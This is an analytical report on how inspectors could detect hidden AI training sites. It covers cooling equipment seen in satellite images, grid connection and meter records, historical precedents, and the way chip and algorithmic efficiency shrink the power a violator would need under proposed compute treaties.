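Satellite images can show cooling equipment regardless of who made or bought it. Epoch AI already uses such images to estimate how much power a data center can use. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that direct information about a site's power is often scarce, and that cooling is a good clue to that power.

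The analyst first identifies the type of equipment, which takes an image sharp enough to show individual fans, with each pixel covering 30 centimeters or less. They then count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. Epoch compared these features with the rated capacity of hundreds of cooling products, and uses the resulting statistical relationship to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The final step is:

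$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling plant also has to remove.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually counts three gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, or 4.396 kW, so this flow corresponds to 212 MW.

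The method isn't always this accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch has found much smaller errors in practice. Two estimates almost exactly matched known cooling capacities. Where Epoch compared the model with other data, such as the number of chips, the estimates were 77 to 118% of the reference value. But Epoch used some of this data to adjust the model, so errors at new sites could well be larger.

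The biggest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, points out that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, the step that went wrong at Fairwater. Inspectors would need a manual for this step and preferably practice visits to declared sites.

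Even a rough count of cooling equipment can expose a large exaggeration. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, Epoch could find only about 350 MW of cooling, as 3DTested reports in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The same check would work on a government that declared 350 MW but had installed cooling for 1 GW.

Cooling equipment is a much better guide to a site's power than to its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google's whole Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s. By late 2028, it expects the site to have 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s, about 4.5 times the compute for 1.7 times the power. Inspectors who counted fans without knowing the type of chip could badly underestimate the site's computing capacity.

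Epoch also usually has some idea where to look. It learned from a news report that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at a site it had already studied in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it hadn't known about. These examples are encouraging for inspectors who can narrow a search to a county, but searching a whole country is much harder.

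### Towers on small buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten found that large cooling towers beside a small building could make a data center stand out in a wide search. In a 2018 US government survey, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had cooling towers, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW of cooling but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, where a row of large cooling towers would be unusual.

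Searching for towers alone would still produce too many candidates. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, almost all of them below that size, so 3% is well over 150,000. The number and size of the towers matter more, since a small office building with a tower usually has just one, on the roof. Some large AI sites have no towers. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, instead has rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each.

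A better test might be to compare a building's total outdoor cooling capacity with its floor area. If a commercial building of 115,000 square feet (about 10,700 square meters) needs 285 tons of cooling, one of 2,000 square meters needs about 53. A 10 MW data center with the same 2,000 square meters needs 2,850 tons, more than fifty times as much. This comparison works with any type of outdoor cooling, though it is less useful if the computers share a large building with a factory that also has cooling.

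Koopmanschap and Barten find few visible signs of a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW. Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. In the United States, buildings with central chillers contain 19% of commercial floor space. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

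Their main test of this pattern is Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might still detect data centers in that range. Also, nobody was trying to hide the sites.

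The rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of misses. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand American commercial buildings, inspectors would have about 6,000 to rule out. They could rule out some of these with more images, but they would still want electricity or equipment records to shorten the list.

### What dry coolers change

Chiller-free designs weaken sales records as evidence more than they weaken satellite images. A cooling company may have one less type of product to report, but the site still has to remove the same amount of heat. If the air passing through dry coolers warms by 10°C, the fans have to move about 8,500 cubic meters of air per second to remove 100 MW. That takes a large area of fans and coils in the open. As Vertiv told Fierce Network, warmer water changes the type of cooling equipment a site needs but doesn't remove the need for it.

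Dry coolers usually take up more room than cooling towers that remove the same heat, because evaporation lets each cubic meter of air carry away more heat. A site that switched from towers to dry coolers would therefore be at least as visible from above. But inspectors could no longer look for towers, which are unusual on small buildings, or use records of the towers' water consumption. From a distance, dry coolers also look much like air-cooled chillers or the condensers on a cold-storage warehouse.

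Measuring the site could also become harder, because the heat a dry cooler removes depends on how much hotter the coolant is than the air. On a 35°C day, the same unit removes roughly twice as much heat from coolant that arrives at 55°C (20 degrees hotter than the air) as from coolant that arrives at 45°C (10 degrees hotter). An analyst who didn't know the coolant's temperature could therefore misjudge the heat removed by about a factor of two.

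Thermal images can help show which units are running, as they did with the turbines in Memphis. The satellite company SatVu advertises this use in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, including checks on whether an operator's stated capacity matches the heat coming from the site. The air from a dry cooler is much cooler than turbine exhaust, so the contrast is weaker, but a large site has many units running at once. An operator could send the heat into a river or a town's heating system instead. This would require fewer fans, but it would warm the river or require large pipes to the town.

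Standard Amazon data centers are a more serious problem for satellite searches than dry coolers. Each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, but Epoch sees no obvious cooling fans outside them. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get denser, but a builder with less dense chips could keep using it.

Even with that gap, inspectors can learn more by looking for cooling equipment than by tracing its sales. Chiller sales records include many unrelated customers, and CDU records could fail along with chip records. Inspectors can see outdoor cooling equipment without anyone's cooperation, and most sites of 10 MW or more have too much of it to pass for an ordinary building's air conditioning.

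## Grid connection requests and approvals

If inspectors find a building with far more cooling than it should need, they can ask the local grid company how much power its owner may draw. The company should know, because nobody can use the grid without its permission. A new connection usually requires transformers and switchgear, but the connection itself is the company's agreement to supply a particular customer with up to a certain number of megawatts at a certain place. Unlike the equipment, it can't be manufactured or kept in stock, and reaching the agreement produces many records.

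### From the first request to the meter

The process varies by country, but the American version is fairly typical. A developer asks the local utility for power and states the site's location, peak load and start date. These details may be all that anyone knows at first. Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June that companies could join the Texas interconnection queue just by filling out an information form.

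Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load on it. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, whether the voltage would stay within limits, and how the site would behave after a fault. The fault check requires a dynamic model, which represents how the site's equipment reacts within fractions of a second. An accurate model of a data center consists mostly of power supplies and cooling motors, so it is very different from a model of a steelworks.

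The developer also has to put down money. Projects in the current Texas study must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state senators by the head of the Texas grid operator. That comes to $5 million for a 100 MW site, which could deter a speculator with ten possible sites, but not a government or a company about to spend more than a billion dollars on chips.

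Next, the utility and the developer sign an agreement that sets the peak load, the dates and who pays for new lines and substations. Under a draft of the Texas rules, summarized by the legal news site Mondaq, the developer would get its whole deposit back only after running at the contracted peak for five years. This would give the utility a financial reason to keep comparing the site's actual load with the contracted peak.

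Once the equipment is installed and tested, the grid company energizes the site by closing a breaker. From then on, a meter records how much electricity the customer uses.

### A fixed address in someone else's files

A grid connection is easier to trace than a transformer or a turbine because it can't be moved. The connection file gives an address and a capacity, the two facts an inspector most wants. In most places only one company runs the local grid, so a builder can't avoid its questions by going to a competitor. A national search would be laborious in the United States, which has roughly 3,000 electricity companies, but less so in China, where two state-owned companies run nearly all of the grid.

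A builder can avoid needing a new grid connection by generating power on site or taking over an existing connection. On-site generation leaves gas and equipment records, but taking over a connection may leave very few records.

Connection records only moderately distinguish AI from other uses of power. A request for 100 MW in one place narrows the possibilities to data centers, cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry, but inspectors must rely on the applicant to say which it is. Wang (2025) reported in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* that cryptocurrency mines made up 8.8% of the 226 GW Texas queue in late 2025. That is about 20 GW of projects that would use power much as an AI data center does.

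The biggest weakness of grid connection records is that the grid company is usually in the same country as the site and often belongs to the state. A foreign turbine maker, by contrast, has its own record of a sale, which the buyer's government can't alter. A government that is hiding a data center may control the only company that has the connection file, and it could leave the site off the list of connections it shares with inspectors. Inspectors would therefore need some way to check that the list is complete.

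### What developers had to disclose in late 2026

No American agency keeps a national list of data centers. State regulators oversee most of a customer's dealings with its utility, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the high-voltage transmission system. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their rules for large loads. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, reports that FERC considered a single national rule but decided writing one would be too inefficient.

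FERC's order to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., shows what the agency wants. One possible definition of a large load, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), is a new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. Whoever buys transmission service for the site, typically a utility, would have to give PJM data on the load and disclose any similar pending requests for the same customer. After the site opened, PJM would receive hourly forecasts and telemetry (a continuous feed of measurements).

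The public would see much less. PJM would publish the total proposed large load, the grid upgrades each request needs, and the estimated cost of those upgrades. It would list the upgrades by type of equipment, so an analyst might be able to match an upgrade to an order for a large transformer without knowing the customer's name.

None of this was in force by late 2026. The June orders didn't change any grid operator's rules (law firm Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan, partly because the plan's method of cutting power to large loads intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM's would study large loads and power plants together in a one-year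 review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which was not among the six. The state has gone further with a 2025 law, SB 6, which set a 75 MW threshold for its new connection standards and lets the state regulator choose a lower one. A 75 MW site could hold roughly 37,000 to 43,000 H100s. A customer requesting a connection must tell its utility about any similar request it is making in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. But SB 6 lets customers withhold or anonymize sensitive details, and it requires the regulator to bar utilities from selling or sharing what they learn.

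ERCOT's current study requires better evidence. ERCOT checks a sample of applicants, who must produce documents such as purchase orders for equipment with long lead times, land agreements and contracts with the site's eventual users. These documents would be very useful to an inspector because they link a grid location to specific transformers and to the company that will run the computers.

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centers from advancing until the state had audited them. Each project must report its owners, expected peak and annual electricity use, any on-site generation and its cooling technology (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The reports go to ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*,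 2026) and hoped to finish by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

The European Union has a much lower threshold. Since 2024, data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power, enough for about 350 H100s, have had to report to a European database every year. The reports cover each data center's owner, location, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. A 2025 technical report for the European Commission found that only about 36% of the data centers covered had reported in the first round. The Commission publishes totals but keeps each site's figures confidential. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, and a secret government project would probably claim that exemption.

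In July 2026, New York stopped issuing environmental permits for data centers that use 50 MW or more, for up to a year. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that the state's environmental department must use the pause to look for further rules. The pause doesn't require anyone to disclose existing data centers, but it makes it easier to tell whether new ones are legal. If construction of a data center that size began during the pause without a permit from before July, inspectors would know it was illegal.

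Texas also shows how poorly a reporting duty can work when companies face few consequences for ignoring it. The Public Utility Commission notified 377 companies of a survey on power and water use, and 28 had responded as of August (Texas Tribune, 2026). A legally required state water survey had a 17% response rate in June (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* reports that about 30% of data centers had answered by late August.

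State officials filled some of the gaps with data on municipal water sales, past consumption and commercial databases. Temple McKinnon, who directs the state's water supply planning, compared this to forensic accounting. Inspectors could work the same way, but their job would be easier if governments made disclosure a condition of grid connection, because developers can ignore a survey with few consequences but can't get power without the grid company.

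### The Texas queue

Requests are the least reliable connection records, though they are the earliest and so ought to give inspectors the most warning. In Texas, large loads seeking a connection rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media. By June 2026, ERCOT was tracking 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The total was more than five times the Texas grid's record demand.

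Much of the requested capacity will never be built. Some requests come from speculators who have no financing or customers and hope to sell their place in the queue. Others are duplicates, and BIC Magazine describes companies applying at several locations and planning to build at whichever turns out best. If a developer requests 1 GW at each of five sites and builds at only one, the queue includes 5 GW of demand, and inspectors would find nothing built at the other four sites.

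Many requests also contain too little information to investigate. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that ERCOT may have only the megawatts, timing and rough location, and that in some cases nobody has confirmed where the site would join the grid.

ERCOT's new process gives some idea of how many requests are serious. It calls its first joint study of large loads Batch Zero. To qualify, a project needed an earlier engineering study and, unless it was already running or well advanced, a dynamic model submitted by July 10. Vegas gave senators these preliminary results:

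| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| No qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| Study, but no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Eligible for Batch Zero | 326 | About 205 |

Two fairly modest requirements removed almost 60% of the capacity. The remaining 205 GW was still more than twice the grid's record demand, so a large part of it probably won't come online either. ERCOT was still checking deposits and documents, and it postponed the study when Abbott ordered the audit.

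Real sites still appear in the queue, but speculative requests make them harder to find. Inspectors would do better to treat requests as leads and concentrate on projects that have signed a connection agreement or received permission to energize. This would give them less warning, but a large site still takes many months to build after the agreement is signed.

Duplicates would be easier to remove if someone could compare all the requests. SB 6 requires developers to disclose only similar requests within Texas, so a developer with one site there and another in Ohio doesn't have to disclose the Ohio request. The limits on sharing also make it hard for one utility to compare its applicants with another's. An inspector would need the names of the real owners, which the governor's audit asks for, and access to the files of several grid operators.

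### A photograph of the Urals grid

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union kept its electricity grid secret, so the CIA had to estimate the connections to its nuclear sites. The agency wanted to know how much uranium and plutonium the country could make, and a plant's output depended directly on its power use. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, published in the CIA's classified journal in 1967, recounts how his colleague Charles Reeves estimated the power going to three nuclear sites in the Urals.

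In August 1958, Reeves, who had worked at the Boston Edison electricity company, found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk, with a wall-sized diagram of the region's power stations, lines and substations. Censors had covered the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture.

Reeves recognized one long panel as the Kama hydroelectric station. It was long enough for the station's unusually large number of generators (24), and its lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. He then followed the lines to other stations and checked his guesses against published facts. A British delegation had counted five generators at one station and eight at another, and he found the same numbers of dots on their panels.

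A Soviet anniversary book gave Reeves an especially useful clue about a missing line, which it said ran 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. When he measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant, well short of Sverdlovsk. Photographs from spy balloons helped him locate other lines. Reeves counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four delegation reports and about 25 photographs taken on the ground among his sources, though Lowenhaupt suspected this count was low.

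In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, and that the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym received 150 MW, give or take 30%. That July, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the enrichment plant's substations, and analysts concluded that his estimate for the plant was about 10% too high.

Reeves's work is a good precedent for measuring a site without the host's cooperation. Power lines and substations are hard to hide, and a modern analyst with commercial satellite images could trace them much faster than Reeves could. His work is weaker evidence that analysts could find an unknown site, because he started from places the CIA already knew or suspected, and the enrichment plant used a large share of the region's power. A later CIA report, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, put the region's generating capacity at 6,500 MW, so the plant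 would have used about 15% of it, compared with 1.5% for a 100 MW data center.

Power use also didn't reveal a site's purpose. Reeves estimated that a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but the CIA couldn't tell what it was until the U-2 photographs showed a site for making and storing nuclear weapons.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining tested what a government could do with full access to its own grid companies. Bitcoin miners run large numbers of specialized computers around the clock. In May 2021, the central government announced a crackdown, and over the following weeks provinces ordered mines to close and electricity companies to disconnect them. In September, national agencies banned mining throughout the country.

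The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated each country's share of the computing power used to mine bitcoin. The last figure in the table comes from Hashrate Index, which tracks the mining industry.

| Date | China's estimated share of bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
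| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge relied on the internet addresses of machines that joined mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power, and miners could make those addresses appear to be abroad. Miners can't have built a fifth of the world's mining capacity in China within a month of the country's share reaching zero, so many had probably kept running and hidden their location. Because miners could disguise their location, the later figures could also be too high or too low. The data company CryptoQuant put the Chinese share at 15 to 20% in late 2025.

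Cambridge estimates that bitcoin mining worldwide used about 11 GW on average in 2022. If Chinese machines were about as efficient as the rest, the 21% share that was missed in China would have used more than 2 GW, or twice the computing load of the largest AI data center operating today.

But the 2 GW was spread over many sites. Mining machines barely need to communicate with each other, so their owners can put them in thousands of ordinary buildings. When the communications regulator in Jiangsu province searched internet traffic for miners in October 2021, it found them at 4,502 internet addresses. Together they used about 260,000 kWh a day, an average of only 11 MW. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to government bodies, universities and companies, which had other reasons to use electricity.

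Large, well-known mines fared worse, and many closed or moved abroad. The American share of mining rose to 38% by January 2022. The ban suggests that grid control works much better against big sites than small ones. AI training is harder to spread across small sites than mining because the chips have to exchange data constantly, though distributed training is making this easier.

A determined government could probably detect more than this case suggests, since some local officials had reasons to tolerate miners who bought surplus electricity and paid taxes. Foreign inspectors could do less, because they could not order grid companies to search their customer records, as Beijing could.

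### Old connections and what meters add

Some Bitcoin miners and AI developers don't need a new grid connection because they can move into a site that already has one. Alcoa stopped smelting aluminum at Rockdale, Texas, in 2008. The site's power supply later attracted Bitcoin miners, including Riot Platforms, which built a 700 MW mine there. In January 2026, Riot leased part of the site to the chip designer AMD for a data center, initially with 25 MW. Only some of these changes would appear as new requests in a connection queue.

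An inspector who read only new connection requests could miss a data center built in place of a closed industrial plant, because the plant's substation may remain usable for years. Transformer records might not help either, since the transformers would already be there. Old connections are common enough for this to matter. A smelter that makes 200,000 tons of aluminum a year draws about 320 MW around the clock, and steelworks, paper mills and chemical plants can also have large connections.

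The old connection does have to be big enough. xAI put its first Memphis data center in a former Electrolux appliance factory, but the factory's supply was far too small. The company had to request another 150 MW from the grid, and that request left a new public record.

To address this gap, inspectors could start with a list of every connection above a certain size, including idle ones. They would then need meter data to find out which ones were in use, because a connection file gives the maximum power a customer may draw rather than the power it actually draws. Large customers' meters commonly record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes. If a closed steelworks went from almost nothing to a steady 80 MW, the change would be obvious in its billing data even though nobody had filed a connection request.

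A steady load could still be a smelter or a bitcoin mine. Faster measurements might distinguish AI training by its rapid swings in power, which a 15-minute average hides. FERC is concerned that conventional monitoring may miss these swings, and has asked PJM whether transmission owners should install equipment that can record them. FERC's aim is to protect the grid, but the same equipment could help inspectors recognize an AI site. Batteries can smooth out the swings, so a site with a smooth load could still be training AI.

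A state-owned utility could also give inspectors false readings. To catch this, they could measure the power entering a region and subtract everything the utility reported:

$$P_{unexplained} = P_{supplied} - \sum P_{metered} - P_{losses}$$

Inspectors can look for unreported sites by subtracting known consumption and normal losses from the power entering a region. The CIA's economists used a version of this method in the Urals, subtracting ordinary consumption from estimated generation. It works best when inspectors can put their own meters on the lines into the region. Suppose a region receives 2,000 MW and normally loses 4 to 6% of it, or 80 to 120 MW, as heat in wires and transformers. A 100 MW site that the utility didn't report would create a gap too large to explain as losses, but a 20 MW site might not.

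The utility could close the gap by adding the site's power to another customer's account. The totals would balance, so inspectors would have to compare each large customer's electricity use with its output. A steel mill that used twice as much power per ton of steel as its competitors would warrant an inspection.

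## How large a hidden site must be before its equipment stands out

Equipment records and satellite images, like regional power accounts, are less useful for finding small sites, because a small enough data center uses the same equipment as a hospital and looks much like one. How much this matters depends on how large a site a violator needs, which depends on what the agreement forbids.

### From a treaty limit to megawatts

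Proposed agreements usually limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some also limit how many operations per second a group of chips can perform. Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they surveyed: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and three proposals from 2025, which are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

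A limit on speed converts directly into chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, so 10¹⁹ operations per second takes 10,000 H100s. Converting a limit on total operations also requires the length of the training run and the chips' utilization, which is the fraction of their top speed that they reach in practice:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{total operations}}{\text{operations per second per chip} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}}$$

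At 40% utilization, one H100 running for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Completing a run of 10²⁵ operations in that time therefore takes about 2,900 H100s. At 1.3 kW per chip, their servers draw about 4 MW. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 290,000 chips and 380 MW.

| Limit | Who proposed it, and what happens above it | H100s | Server power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s in one place | Scher: monitoring | 16 | 0.02 |
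| 10¹⁷ operations per second | Miotti: license | 100 | 0.13 |
| 10¹⁸ operations per second | Aguirre: license | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁹ operations per second | Miotti: ban | 10,000 | 13 |
| 10²⁰ operations per second | Aguirre: ban | 100,000 | 130 |
| 10²² operations | Scher: monitoring | 3 | 0.004 |
| 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Scher: ban | 29 | 0.04 |
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher: ban | 290 | 0.4 |
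| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah: ban; Miotti and Aguirre: license | 2,900 | 4 |
| 10²⁷ operations | Miotti and Aguirre: ban | 290,000 | 380 |

The strictest and loosest limits require very different searches. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, draw as much power as about 20 American homes. The site for 10²⁷ operations would need 500 to 600 MW, including cooling and other overheads, which would put it among the largest data centers operating today.

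Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Their ban would have covered some models released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The 100 days are also an assumption. A company racing its competitors wants to finish quickly, but a secret project under an agreement that lasts for decades might not need to. Over one year, 10²⁷ operations would take about 79,000 H100s and 100 MW of server power, and over three years, about 26,000 H100s and 34 MW. Limits on computing speed avoid this problem because they apply however long the site runs.

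### The same training runs on a current chip

The H100 came out in 2022, and Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, is much faster. Nvidia describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kW per chip. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but good enough for much of training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate the cost of training runs.

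The next table keeps the 100 days and 40% utilization. Its power figures are for the whole site, including cooling.

| Training run (operations) | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 chips, 0.5 to 0.6 MW | 72 chips, 0.2 MW | 17 chips, 0.04 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 chips, 5 to 6 MW | 720 chips, 1.8 MW | 170 chips, 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 chips, 51 to 59 MW | 7,200 chips, 18 MW | 1,700 chips, 4 MW |
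| 10²⁷ | 290,000 chips, 510 to 590 MW | 72,000 chips, 180 MW | 17,000 chips, 41 MW |

A single rack of 72 Rubin chips could reach the threshold of Scher and colleagues' ban. The 10²⁶ row is more worrying, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have likely exceeded that number. A violator with Rubin chips could reach 10²⁶ in 100 days at a site of 4 to 18 MW.

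The 8-bit figures are probably too low, because a real run would do some of its steps in 16-bit arithmetic and faster chips are harder to keep supplied with data. Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kW also looks low, because its newest racks use more than 190 kW, or over 2.6 kW per chip before cooling. But even a site twice as large as the table suggests would be small by 2026 standards.

Performing 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would take about 600 MW on the less efficient chips at Huawei's Horinger site. The site doesn't seem likely to become more efficient soon. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW, or about 2.5 kW per H100-equivalent, up from 2.1 kW now.

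All these figures are for training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of four Rubin chips drawing about 10 kW. If a dangerous model already exists, searching for transformers or cooling towers will not find the people running it.

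### How efficiency shrinks the site

Because better algorithms and training data reduce the operations needed for a given capability every year, governments would have to keep lowering their limits and searching for smaller sites. Estimates of how quickly this happens differ enormously:

| Source | Yearly reduction in the computing needed for a given capability |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study | 2 to 6 times |
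| Scher and colleagues | 3 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16 or 60 times, depending on the method |

The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work. For each level of capability, the paper identifies the model that reached it with the least computing, then measures how quickly that minimum fell. The weighted average across levels is a 60-fold fall per year and the median is 16-fold, but the weights are subjective.

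Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of this type are based on only a few models. Some of these estimates are absurd, such as 30,000 times a year. Its own figure of 10 is a best guess that also includes improvements made after a model's initial training.

Chips improve more slowly, doing about 40% more computing per watt each year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Rubin, which came four years after the H100, needs about a third as much power for the same 16-bit work, fairly close to the quarter that 40% a year would give.

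If algorithms reduce the computing needed by a factor of *a* each year, the power needed for a fixed capability after *t* years is:

$$P_t = \frac{P_0}{(1.4 \times a)^t}$$

For a capability that takes a 100 MW site today, this gives the following times until 10 MW is enough:

| Yearly reduction from algorithms | Reduction including better chips | Time from 100 MW to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 6.8 years |
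| 2 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 1.6 years |
| 10 times | 14 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 84 times | 6 months |

The first row shows what an agreement might achieve if it stopped research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose. The other rows show why they consider this necessary. Even at a fairly slow rate of progress, searching for large equipment would stop being useful against that capability after only a couple of years. A sudden discovery could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

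A hidden project might not benefit from all of this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If future gains also depend on scale, a project confined to small sites would improve more slowly than the big companies.

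This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, but the conclusions extend to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as many. Epoch AI also thinks much of the recent progress came from better data, which could help small projects too. One method, distillation, trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of the computing. Distillation could help a violator catch up with existing models, but would be less useful for getting ahead of them.

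The largest legal sites are growing. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used in the largest language model training runs grows fivefold each year. If an agreement froze capabilities at today's level, a violator would at first need a very large site to exceed that level. As algorithms improved, a site the size of an ordinary data center could become enough.

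### What a 100 MW site has to buy

The table gives a rough list of equipment for a site that draws 100 MW at its peak, of which about 70 to 85 MW goes to computing. No site would buy everything listed, since some items are alternatives to others and backup generators are optional for training.

| Equipment | Amount for 100 MW | Yearly total for comparison | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Two of 120 MVA, so that one can fail | 739 GVA, US need in 2030 under high growth | 0.03% |
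| Medium-voltage switchgear | Several dozen cabinets | No reliable count | Unknown |
| Gas turbines | Three of 50 MW, including a spare | Over 100 GW, expected world demand in 2026 | 0.15% |
| Piston engines, instead of turbines | 40 to 50 of 2.5 MW | No reliable count | Unknown |
| Backup generators | 50 of 2.5 MW | No reliable count | Unknown |
| Chillers | 20,000 to 24,000 tons of cooling | No reliable count | Unknown |
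| Coolant distribution units | 50 to 400, depending on their size | 88,000 sold worldwide in 2025 | 0.06 to 0.5% |
| AI chips | 40,000 Rubin chips | 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026 | 0.7% |

The yearly totals mix sales, orders and a forecast, so the shares are accurate only to within a factor of a few. But they show that a 100 MW site's purchases of the other equipment, like its purchases of transformers, would be too small to notice in the totals, so inspectors need individual orders with addresses.

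At that level of detail, a 100 MW site is fairly conspicuous. Few customers order two 120 MVA transformers, and fewer also install 20,000 tons of cooling at the same place. There also aren't many sites to check. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centers above 100 MW. The number has certainly grown since. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of that size announced since early 2021, although many may never open. Inspectors could visit every data center above 100 MW, along with the smelters and steelworks that use as much power.

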